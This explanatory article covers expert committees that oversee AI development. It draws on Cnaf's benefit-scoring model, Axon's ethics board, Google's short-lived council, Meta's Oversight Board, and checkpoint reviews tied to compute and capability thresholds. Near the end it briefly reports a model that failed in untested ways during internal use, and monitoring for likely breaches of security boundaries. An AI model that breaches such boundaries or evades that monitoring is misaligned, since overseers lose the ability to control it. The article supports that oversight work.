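# Independent expert committees that oversee AI development across its lifecycle

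## What an internal expert committee does

An internal expert committee is a standing group of experts who review artificial intelligence (AI) work that they did not do. It sits inside or beside the organisation that builds or uses the AI. Banks, hospitals, software companies and public agencies have such committees. Members usually come from several fields, such as statistics, law, ethics and security, as well as the field where the system will be used. They read a project's plans, test results and monitoring data, question the people who run it, and send recommendations to the decision-maker, such as a manager, a board or the head of an agency. The idea comes from medical research, where ethics boards review studies on human subjects.

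Published descriptions agree on most of this but differ on how much power the committee has. In CSIRO's *RAI Risk Committee*, an entry in a catalogue of "responsible AI" (RAI) practices from Australia's national science agency, the committee approves projects and then monitors them. The British Alan Turing Institute's *Internal Review Boards* describes a board with much the same members, but lists among the board's weaknesses that it may have little authority and that managers may ignore its advice.

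### An example: scoring benefit files

France's national family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), uses a statistical model to pick some of the files that inspectors check. Cnaf's local offices pay 13.8 million households, partly based on what households declare about their income and family, and these declarations contain mistakes. According to Cnaf's press pack *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the version of the model in use since January 2026 identifies the files most likely to involve an overpayment of more than €600 over six months.

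The program uses logistic regression. It multiplies each of a short list of facts about a file by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. One formula uses 17 facts and covers periods before a 2025 reform that pre-fills income declarations; another uses 11 and covers periods after it. An inspector sees the score and decides whether to open a check. The program is much smaller than the systems that run chatbots, which makes it easier to follow what a committee could have changed, and when.

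Cnaf's ethics committee first met in March 2025. The minutes, Cnaf's *Séance d'installation du comité d'éthique* (2025), list five outside experts, five people from associations that represent claimants, six from Cnaf's own board and five staff. The director general, Nicolas Grivel, told them that the committee would hold discussions and make recommendations but would not make decisions.

### What a committee can still change at each stage

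The AI lifecycle is the series of stages a system passes through: design, data collection, training, testing, internal use, release, monitoring and retirement. As a system moves through these stages, evidence about it accumulates, but it becomes harder to change. At the design stage, a committee can redirect a project with little more than a meeting, but it has little to go on except the developers' intentions. By release it has test results, but any serious change means redoing work.

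At the design stage, developers are still deciding whether to build the system and what it should predict. Drukarch and Viktorova, in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, advise involving reviewers this early, when they can still halt a project. For the benefits model, reviewers could ask why the fund wants to find overpayments and not people who receive too little, why the threshold is €600, and whether picking files at random would be enough. Cnaf's committee took up questions of this kind later in the process. According to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique* (2025), the model that the fund presented at the June 2025 meeting already had its target, data and 17 variables. In November a working group considered a €1,000 threshold. According to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the fund said that it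 could not measure the effect without building a complete new model, which it judged disproportionate, and that earlier statistics had pointed to no better threshold. The question would have taken far less work to answer before the model was built, but the committee did not exist then.

Data collection determines which cases the system learns from. Cnaf used two samples of checks, from 2022 and 2023, that represent the whole claimant population. France Travail, the French employment agency, trained a comparable model on 60,000 past checks to flag jobseekers who may not be looking for work, according to *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that campaigns against both models. A committee could ask how the agency chose those 60,000 cases, since a model trained on selected cases can reproduce the selection. It could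 also ask developers to exclude some data. Cnaf excluded nationality, gender, address and behavioural data such as logins to the claimant's online account.

During training, the developers choose a method and decide how to divide the data into categories. A committee can ask for a method that people can explain and a reason for every variable. One of Cnaf's variables sorts households by the adults' working situation, and 98% of single parents fall into the category "other situations", whether or not they have a job. The working group recommended that Cnaf explain the categories or redraw them. Redrawing them during training requires another training run, and doing so after testing also requires new tests.

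Testing gives the first figures on whom the system will affect. Cnaf tested its model from April to July 2025. In October it reported, in its *Séance du comité d'éthique* (2025), that the model targeted overpayments better than the 2018 version. Committee members then asked about indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule weighs more heavily on one group, and about single parents in particular. By November they had learned that 31% of single-parent files had a long-lasting overpayment, compared with 18% of all files. The working group expected single parents to make up about half of the checks if the fund checked 1% of households, and 40 to 43% if it checked 5%. So the number of checks, which is not part of the model, affects how heavily they fall on one group. At this stage a committee can ask for such breakdowns, more tests or a different cut-off. If it has the power, it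 can also impose a hold, which is a delay until the developers meet stated conditions.

Internal use is the period when staff work with the system on a limited scale. According to La Quadrature du Net, France Travail had already run two campaigns of about 7,000 tests each when it showed its model to its AI ethics committee in December 2025. The committee could still ask the agency to limit the wider roll-out, but it was too late to ask whether the agency should try the model at all.

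*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a paper on AI tools in heart medicine, recommends that before a tool is released, the oversight body approve its intended use, eligible population, prohibited uses, monitoring measures, incident reporting route and update procedure. In the benefits case, a prohibited use might be stopping someone's payments based on the score alone. A committee can ask for a narrower release, and some can veto the release altogether.

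Monitoring shows how people use the system in practice. Under the 2018 model, inspectors left 37% of the highest-scoring files unchecked for twelve months, so statistics about scores can't be read directly as statistics about checks. For that reason, Cnaf's working group wanted data from real use. At this stage a committee can press for retraining, tighter limits or withdrawal, but the system has already affected claimants. Written guidance on monitoring is thin. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* summarises a review of 25 frameworks for clinical AI, in which 84% covered planning and 24% covered improvement after deployment.

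Retiring a system involves deciding what replaces it, who keeps the records and what happens to open cases. Cnaf's 17-variable formula will go out of use in March 2027, when checks will no longer cover periods before the reform. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* extends the committee's work to retirement and recommends preparing a rollback plan in advance for high-risk uses.

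### Committee, auditor, board, regulator

Several other bodies could examine the same benefits model, and each would do something different with it.

| Body | What it would do with the benefits model | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Development team | Measure how often high scores lead to real overpayments, and fix faults | Changes to the model, within its brief |
| Risk department | Weigh the model against the fund's other risks, such as lawsuits and data leaks | Varies; it usually reports to management |
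| Expert committee | Question the target, the data and the results by group, before and after release | Often nothing; sometimes a hold or a veto |
| External auditor | Check whether the fund's controls work as it claims, for example whether inspectors really decide | Findings, but no say over the project |
| Board of directors | Decide whether the fund should use such a tool, and who answers for it | The final word inside the organisation |
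| Regulator | Test the model against the law, as it would any other agency's | Whatever orders and penalties the law allows |
| National advisory panel | Advise the government on whether welfare bodies should score claimants at all | Nothing about any single model |

In practice, an internal committee can overlap with other departments. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners in 2023, eight of whom worked with a review board. In the two finance organisations, the board consisted of model risk officers, so it had nearly the same members as the risk department.

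Auditors differ from committees mostly in when they work and what they examine. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes audits as focusing on a system's outcomes, mainly after deployment. It reserves "assurance" for work that also examines how people built the system and that continues through the whole lifecycle, which is closer to what a committee does. Large organisations often have internal audit as well, which evaluates governance and controls and reports directly to the board, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains. Internal audit would check whether the ethics committee met, saw the test results and got an answer, but it would not reopen the question of single parents.

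Unlike a regulator or a court, an internal expert committee cannot make legally binding decisions. Cnaf's working group noted that, after a European ruling known as Schufa, a score may count as an automated decision if it effectively settles the outcome, even when a person is involved. A committee can warn the fund of that risk, but it cannot rule on whether a particular score counts as an automated decision.

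### The case for a committee

People inside a project see its faults first but have reasons to continue despite them. Of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed, 13 mentioned a tension between responsible practice and profit, and three said their organisations prioritised rapid deployment over ethics.

People outside, on the other hand, struggle to get information. When La Quadrature du Net asked Cnaf for its source code, Cnaf refused, saying that publication would hamper the fight against fraud. The group's lawyer, Bastien Le Querrec, describes what followed in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*. In December 2022, the French commission on access to administrative documents held that Cnaf had to release only superseded versions. In 2023, Cnaf handed over the 2011 and 2014 versions with some criteria blacked out. *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme,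 mais la transparence s'arrête là*, from the technology site Clubic, reports that Cnaf published the new model's code in January 2026 but not the training data. By contrast, the members of the ethics committee received abundant documentation months before launch and could question Cnaf's staff about it.

Kim and colleagues find the same trade-off in auditing, where insiders may have conflicts of interest and outsiders may lack data. An internal expert committee is meant to have an insider's access to data without the conflicts of interest. How well it achieves this depends on how independent it is.

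The French case is also a reason not to expect too much from access. La Quadrature du Net had only old code, but it ran simulations and published them in 2023. It now leads 25 organisations that want France's highest administrative court to ban the scoring, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The French rights ombudsman told the court that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established", as Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reported. The ombudsman gave that opinion in October 2025, when the 2018 model was still in use. Cnaf told the committee's first meeting that outside questions since late 2022 had drawn press attention to its algorithms. That pressure probably led to the committee's creation.

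### The case against

Review takes time and money. A finance interviewee told Hadley and colleagues that low-risk models pass almost at once, while complex ones take two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, approving a tool for use with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Seven interviewees said their organisations saw governance as losing money because it slowed development. Three said their boards matched the depth of review to the risk, which answers much of this objection.

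Committee review can make it harder to hold managers responsible, because they can point to the committee when something goes wrong. Four interviewees worked in organisations where one official approved algorithms. This arrangement was fast and gave a clear chain of command, but one person may know too little, have too much work or face a conflict of interest. Three of those four organisations also had a review board, and keeping both seems right. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* likewise requires a named clinical owner for each tool in addition to the oversight body.

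A committee can also lend a project more credit than its powers justify. Cnaf's press pack presents the committee as one of the safeguards around the model. Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (2026) then said that the committee can impose changes, although Grivel had told the members that it could not.

### Reviews, a register and a route

To work, a committee needs checkpoint reviews that must happen before a project continues, an algorithm register that lists the organisation's models with standard information about each, and a way to get its recommendations to someone who has to address them.

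Without a register, the committee sees only the models that teams choose to bring to it. One health board in Hadley and colleagues' sample reviewed models during development only on request. A register also shows which models fall outside a committee's remit, which somebody still has to know about. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a committee at UW Health, an American hospital system, that does not oversee models with no clear connection to care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay.

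A register without reviews only lists models. It could include Cnaf's model and all its variables without anyone having to ask about single parents. Duke University's health system combines a register with reviews at checkpoints that act as stop points in development, and 52 models had come under the scheme when its designers published it, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*.

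A good review can still be ignored. Cnaf publishes its committee's recommendations and any disagreements, so they are at least hard to hide. But the role that Grivel set out at the first meeting did not require the fund to follow a recommendation or to give reasons for refusing. Drukarch and Viktorova would tie the result of a review to a project's approval, budget and timetable. A director can also easily dismiss advice that has no test results behind it or that concerns a version no longer in use.

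### Many names, different powers

Internal expert committees follow no standard model, and their names don't reliably indicate their powers. Hadley and colleagues describe eight boards, which they call "algorithm review boards", though none officially had that name and most had names of their own. Five could approve or reject a project. Of these, one decided by majority vote, one by unanimity, two by consensus and one through its co-chairs. The other three, including the only government board and the only one at a technology company, had no decision power. The sample is small and was recruited partly at a conference on fairness in computing, so it shows the variety of arrangements but not how common each one is.

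Some organisations divide the work among several bodies. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, has separate templates for an algorithmic risk committee, an ethics committee and a testing and evaluation committee. The software company SAP has both an external advisory board and an internal ethics committee, according to *SCOR* (2025). In France, an amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed an "ethics and transparency committee" for every body that runs a compulsory social security scheme. Its tasks would include devising indicators of how many checks come from algorithms and how well those checks work, which is closer to compiling statistics than to vetoing projects.

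## Membership and independence

Committee members are independent to the extent that the people whose work they review have no power over them. That depends on who appoints, pays and can remove the members, what information they get, how free they are to form their own judgement, and whether they can publish it. A member can be very independent in one of these respects and barely independent in another.

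A committee member on the company's staff and one from outside it can differ less in independence than most people would assume. For example, one member might be a company engineer whose contract forbids the company to dismiss, demote or transfer her because of her committee work, while another might be a university professor to whom the company pays an annual fee.

### An engineer and a professor

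Companies usually choose a committee's first members, and they can pick an outsider who is likely to agree with them as easily as they can pick an employee. An outsider's appointment is therefore no more independent than an employee's unless someone other than the company makes it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that a separate formation committee choose the first members and that the oversight committee choose later ones, so that the company can't steer it over time. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, picked the first members of its AI ethics board in 2018. According to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), those members suggested later ones and the existing board ratified them. Some members then worried that the board would perpetuate itself.

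Pay gives the company a stronger hold over the engineer, whose whole salary comes from it, than over an outside member who receives only fees. Axon gave each board member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, and some members declined the meeting fee or gave it away. A professor can probably do without $15,000 but may find it harder to do without the company's computers. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, which influences the questions they ask. Requiring members to declare their fees would not reveal that dependence.

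The engineer's contract helps her most if the company wants to remove her. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for a member's substantive decisions. The professor may have no such protection, because if his appointment runs for a year, the company can simply let it lapse. However, the engineer's contract protects her job, not the committee. Management can disband an internal committee at any time, leaving her employed but with nothing to review.

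She also has better access to information, because she knows whom to ask and can talk to the people who ran the tests. The professor has only public information and whatever the company shares. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents, sometimes without meaning to. They advise committees to cross-check several sources, since managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative. Axon's board sent detailed questions to engineers and product managers, and said it could not have done its work without their detailed answers.

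A contract can do little to protect a committee member's judgement. An engineer from the company may have helped design its tests, own shares in it and have friends on the project. These ties can lead her to see the project as her colleagues do, even if nobody threatens her. A professor is more detached from the project, unless he hopes the company will hire him.

Both have probably signed a confidentiality agreement, which limits what they can publish. Axon's agreements let members of its AI Ethics Board discuss a product once the company had made it public, but not while it was in development or if the company dropped it. The agreements were one reason some civil-rights advocates were reluctant to join. The board defended the agreements, saying that Axon's staff talked more openly as a result. That openness is a benefit, but the agreements also prevent members from warning the public about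 a product before the company announces it.

A committee with both kinds of member has some protection against these weaknesses, because the engineer knows where to look and the professor risks less by reporting what they find.

### The five design questions

Schuett and colleagues wrote for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They divide the design of a committee into five questions.

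| Question | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What are its responsibilities? | Advise the board of directors; oversee releases and publications; support risk assessments; review risk management; interpret ethics principles; hear whistleblowers | More checks, but other teams may take less care if they rely on them |
| What is its legal structure? | A separate legal entity under contract, or part of the company | A separate entity is more independent; an internal committee learns more, and sooner |
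| Who are its members? | Usually 10 to 20 people; full-time, part-time or a few hours a week; unpaid or paid | Large committees can take more cases; small ones agree more easily, but one member's conflict of interest matters more |
| How does it decide? | By simple or special majority; at regular or emergency meetings; with binding or advisory force | Binding decisions are probably more effective, but companies resist them |
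| What resources does it have? | Money from the company, a trust or philanthropists; company information or its own enquiries; outside experts | The company's money and information are easy to get but may bias the committee |

The committee's legal structure largely determines whether its decisions can bind the company. A separate entity can sign a contract requiring the company to follow its decisions. Even then, the committee can't physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract. The contract might also let the company's directors override a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the committee. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a contract. A separate entity could also serve several companies and build up expertise, as commercial ethics boards do in medicine.

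An internal committee has no contract to rely on. Its power to reject projects, if it has any, comes from the organisation's own rules, and the organisation can take it away. Some of the boards in Hadley and colleagues' sample had this power. Advisory committees can apply pressure in other ways, such as publishing their advice if their agreements allow it, and their members can threaten to resign. Employees who agree with the committee can threaten to leave, which matters to a company that struggles to hire.

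Voting rules can also affect results. In a committee of ten, a majority of all members is six. If only seven attend and the rules count those present, four votes are enough. High thresholds make inaction more likely. A committee that can meet only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency on its own initiative.

Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, put the committee's power ahead of its independence. They want a senior executive, ideally the chief risk officer, to chair the committee and sign off on every AI project, and they want the committee to have a veto. Two of them work for BCG, a consultancy that has advised some of the companies they discuss. Their committee would easily get management's attention, but its chair would answer to the chief executive, who may want the project to go ahead. It would therefore need outside members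 who can publish a dissent. Candelon et al. do say that a committee must be able to publish its recommendations and state whether the company followed them.

Schuett and colleagues think that other parts of the company could do everything a committee does, whatever its design, but that a committee is worth having as an extra layer of defence when the stakes are high.

### Why more members may not help

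Suppose a committee of seven has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a safeguard works, and each member is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that exactly *k* members are right is C(7,*k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(7−*k*), where C(7,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of seven. The majority is right if at least four members are. The chances for four, five, six and seven members are 0.227, 0.318, 0.247 and 0.082, which add up to 0.874, so the majority is right about 87% of the time. With 21 members, it is right about 97% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem.

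Now suppose that all seven members read the same management briefing. In four cases out of five they adopt its conclusion, which is right 70% of the time, and in the fifth they work out the answer separately. Each member is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is now right in only 73.5% of cases (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 87.4%), so most of the gain from having seven members is lost. Tripling the committee to 21 members raises the figure to just 75.5%, while a majority of three members who always work separately is right in 78% of cases.

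The four-in-five share is only an illustration, but the more often members follow the briefing, the less their number matters. A real briefing may be worse than this one, because the people who write it often want a particular answer. A committee would do better to have one member read the raw test results, another interview the engineers and a third commission an outside test. Members can also write down their views before hearing each other's.

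### Google's council, 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight outside members, including a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former diplomat. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. The council would have no veto and no set agenda, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019). Its reports would help Google judge whether projects broke the company's AI principles.

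One of the members, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that Google had told her it wanted people who knew things its staff didn't, would say exactly what they thought, and would change their minds when they learned something new. At the first meeting, the members were to spend a whole day looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition.

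That meeting never took place. Critics objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because Google staff had already protested against the company's work on drone imagery for the US military. They objected more strongly to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fortune (2019) reported that Google employees published an open letter calling for her removal and citing her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. More than 2,400 employees signed, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, and the economist Alessandro Acquisti announced he would not take his seat. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it with a note at the top of Walker's post.

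Google controlled the appointment and removal of the council's members. It had picked all eight, so an objection to any of them was also an objection to Google's choice, and the company could end the dispute by closing the council. Schuett and colleagues see the case as a reason for a separate formation committee. Such a committee might still have chosen James, but Google could have left the dispute to the committee, and with fixed terms the other members could have kept meeting.

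The members had independent judgement, and they were unpaid, so Google had no fee to withhold. Bryson defends the mix of members, arguing that the council was meant to bring in people Google would never employ. The majority calculation partly supports her, because people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistakes. But even if the council had survived, it might have had little effect. Candelon and colleagues note that Google had not made clear which projects the council would monitor or which executive would act on its advice.

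### Axon's board, 2018 to 2022

Axon's board lasted four years and had some success. In 2019 it advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to develop face-matching products because of the state of the technology, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the board's meetings and research. Axon had also committed to operating principles, including involving the board at the earliest possible stage of a new product.

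In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023), written entirely by former board members or Policing Project staff, recounts the review that followed, which took more than a year. A subcommittee did research and consulted Axon's staff, and the board narrowed the question to a pilot in which police would use a drone only where an officer might otherwise have to shoot someone. The board drew up safeguards, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a lock that would prevent firing until a supervisor had confirmed that it was lawful. In May 2022 it then voted eight to four against the pilot, even if Axon adopted every safeguard.

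Less than three weeks later, on 2 June, Axon announced a different plan. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, it wanted to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. The board had not reviewed this use and had not yet explained its vote on the pilot to the company. Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known their role was advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time, they said, the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

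MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had argued that the Taser drone idea needed to be part of the public conversation about school safety. He also regretted that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, one of the nine who resigned, answered that Smith was "jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Friedman had the better case, because a public debate could have waited for the board's report, which its members had just begun to write.

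This board lacked independent access to information because Axon decided when to consult it and about what. The members pleaded with the company to pull back before the announcement, but they had no chance to review the new use. They also could not publish with full independence, because their confidentiality agreements barred them from warning the public about an unannounced product without Axon's consent. Neither problem was caused by the choice of members or their pay.

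The board also had too little power, since even fully informed members could only have advised. In this case, a right to delay the announcement until they had reviewed the new plan would have been enough, without a permanent veto.

The resignations stopped the drone project for the time being, but members can resign only once. The board disbanded, and Axon set up a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The old board had advised against this technology but no longer existed to judge whether it had improved enough. According to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada*, Friedman said there had been too little public debate, testing and expert vetting, while Smith maintained that the pilot was not a product launch.

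### Meta's Oversight Board as a model

Meta's Oversight Board rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2026, two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos, argued in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the companies building the most advanced AI should set up similar bodies before a disaster forces them to. Such a body would make some decisions that bind the company and other recommendations that the company must answer in public. The company could not take back the body's funding. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. The body would control its own membership, publish its reasons, and apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as international human rights law.

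Google could not have closed a council with its own funding and fixed terms, and a duty to answer recommendations would have forced Axon to respond to the eight-to-four vote. Yoshino and Lemos contrast their proposal with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees serve one-year terms under an agreement that is not public.

A company can pay for a committee without paying its members directly, as Meta does. Meta funds a trust several years ahead, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the members. The annual budget was $20 million when Schuett and colleagues described it. Members work part-time, reportedly for six-figure sums. Meta still appoints the trustees, so the separation is incomplete.

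By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The board has an interest in reporting a high figure, and a company can adopt part of a recommendation without changing much. The figure still suggests that advice influences a company that has to respond to it publicly.

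The case for binding decisions is harder to apply to AI. Yoshino and Lemos concede that moderating content differs from governing AI, but argue that both pose the same problem of restraining private power. Board members can read a disputed post themselves, whereas members who review an AI model depend on tests that the company may have designed and run, which could seriously weaken their independence. Meta also loses little when it restores one post, but a blocked release could cost an AI developer a large part of its revenue. Meta's willingness to be bound on posts is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would agree to be bound on releases. A duty to reply in public seems a more realistic first demand.

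### Finding members who can judge the work

Even a committee with secure funding and fixed terms needs members who understand the systems. Hatheway writes that most researchers who can evaluate the most advanced models work for the companies under review. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. A company could reasonably object that a fully independent committee would not be competent to review its work.

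Technical expertise matters most for questions such as whether a test could have missed a dangerous ability. It matters much less for questions such as whether armed drones belong in schools, on which a civil-rights lawyer may know more than an engineer. A committee therefore needs some members who can check the evidence, but not all of them have to be able to build a model.

A committee can get technical members through secondment, in which a company lends it an employee for a fixed period. The employee brings current knowledge but will return to an employer whose opinion affects her career. Borrowing from a company with no stake in the product is safer. Miles Brundage, who was among those who resigned from Axon's board, worked on policy research at OpenAI, which did not sell police drones. But an employee of one leading AI developer who reviewed another's model would see a competitor's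 secrets, and her employer might gain from a delay. Seconded staff could still explain the tests as non-voting advisers, an arrangement that Schuett and colleagues mention for specialists.

Cooling-off periods can apply before or after someone serves. Requiring new members to have left the company at least two years earlier would weaken their loyalty to it, but would also exclude the people who know the current systems. It makes more sense to bar recent employees only from reviewing projects that they or their close colleagues worked on. A ban on joining the company after serving addresses the risk that members will favor it in the hope of a job. But good candidates may refuse to serve if the ban rules out a major employer, so it should be short and cover only companies whose work they reviewed.

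Under the conflict-of-interest rules that Schuett and colleagues require, members declare their ties and abstain when they have a stake in the result. The declaration should cover fees, shares, research grants, free computing power and discussions about jobs. Abstention works only if enough members remain. If a committee of seven needs four to vote and four have ties to the company, the other three can't decide anything, and the project may go ahead without a review. Substitute members would prevent that.

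Of these remedies, only public funding would increase the number of people who can judge advanced AI without depending on the companies that make it. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities or non-profits, with their own computers and with money from governments and philanthropists. Even METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, receives computing credits from the AI companies it works with. Schuett and colleagues think it implausible that a state would fund a company's own ethics board, but public money could employ experts at independent institutes, and company committees could draw members from there. Governments have their own interests, so the institutes would need protection from ministers as well as from companies. They would also take years to build, whereas conflict-of-interest rules can start at once.

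## Reviews at set points in development

Axon's board missed the most important decision because the company chose when to consult it. Checkpoint reviews remove that choice by having the organisation decide in advance where a project must stop and wait for the committee's answer.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to start a large training run for a new model using reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

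The review begins with a trigger, an event that makes it compulsory. Here, the company's rules require a review of any run that will use more than a stated amount of computing power. A numerical limit works better than a phrase such as "a significant run", because the people who want to start the run would decide whether it was significant.

The team then sends the committee an evidence package. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a developer could share before a run: when it will begin and end, how much computing power it will use, what the data contain, how capable the model is expected to become, whether it will approach a risk threshold, and how the company will monitor risks during training. An internal committee also needs the previous model's test results and a report of anything unexpected that model did. The committee should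 draw up the list of documents itself, because a team that picks its own evidence will leave out whatever it considers unimportant.

Members read the package and send back questions, ideally about its unstated assumptions. If the plan relies on staff answering alerts, members might ask who is on duty on a Sunday night. If the tests found no dangerous ability, they might ask whether the tests would have detected one. They might also ask what result would make the team stop the run, because a team that can't answer has no plan for stopping.

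When several departments review a project, their decisions can conflict. In *A multistage, interdisciplinary approach to AI assessments*, Flores, a privacy specialist, describes a privacy team that wants data moved to a separate table while a security team approves sending them from the original one. Flores proposes that a central council set the order of the assessments and a deadline for each. Deadlines stop reviewers from stalling a project, but the rules also need to cover what happens when the committee misses one. High-risk work should stay on hold until the committee responds. Otherwise a team could get approval by submitting a very long package and waiting for the deadline to pass.

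The committee can give one of four answers. "Go" lets the run start as planned, and "go with conditions" lets it start within limits, such as no internet access. "Hold" delays the run, and "stop" cancels it. A committee with no power to decide can give these answers as recommendations.

During limited internal use in 2026, an OpenAI model for long-running tasks failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access, which was a hold in this section's terms. It then built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and restored limited access, which was a go with conditions.

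Conditions are useful only if the team can fail them, so a committee might require the team to show that alerts reach a person in time, instead of asking it to "improve monitoring", which is too vague to fail. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a testable rule at OpenAI, which aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

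The committee then records its decision, the evidence it saw, its reasons, any dissent, and an owner and a date for each condition. The record must also give the model's version number from the organisation's register, or nobody could later tell whether the approval covers the model in use.

Finally, someone outside the project checks that the team has met the conditions. A committee has the most influence before work resumes, so it should require the team to meet important conditions before the restart, rather than by a date some weeks later. It can also let some of the work resume before the rest. In August 2026, OpenAI assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, and a significant number stayed paused until it had upgraded the systems they ran on.

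### What should set off a review

Organisations use six main kinds of trigger, and each of them misses something.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Every three months | Anything that happens between dates |
| Lifecycle stage | Before internal use begins | Changes during a long stage |
| Training compute | Each doubling of computing power | Gains from better methods or new tools |
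| Capability threshold | The model can carry out a cyberattack unaided | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Material change | Retraining, or access to new data | Changes that the team considers minor |
| Incident | The model gets into a system without permission | The harm done before anyone noticed |

Reviews can be tied to computing power, which is hard to dispute because a team knows in advance how much it will use. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time "effective" computing power doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. "Effective" computing power also counts gains from better training methods. It is uncertain how far apart the tests can safely be. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to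 pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. It says risk could conceivably change over a threefold increase or less, and so favors OpenAI's doublings over the wider steps that Anthropic, a competitor, used at the time.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a new review. It reflects what a committee cares about more closely than a threshold based on computing power does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

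Thresholds work only if somebody tests for them during training, so another trigger has to determine when to test. Developers may also be tempted to wait until they are certain a model has crossed a threshold before they act. In August 2026, however, OpenAI slowed its work partly because of "preliminary evidence" that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In December, OpenAI proposed a shared set of thresholds, each of which all leading developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. The proposal left open where the first threshold would lie and how a developer could pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from ai-today.org.

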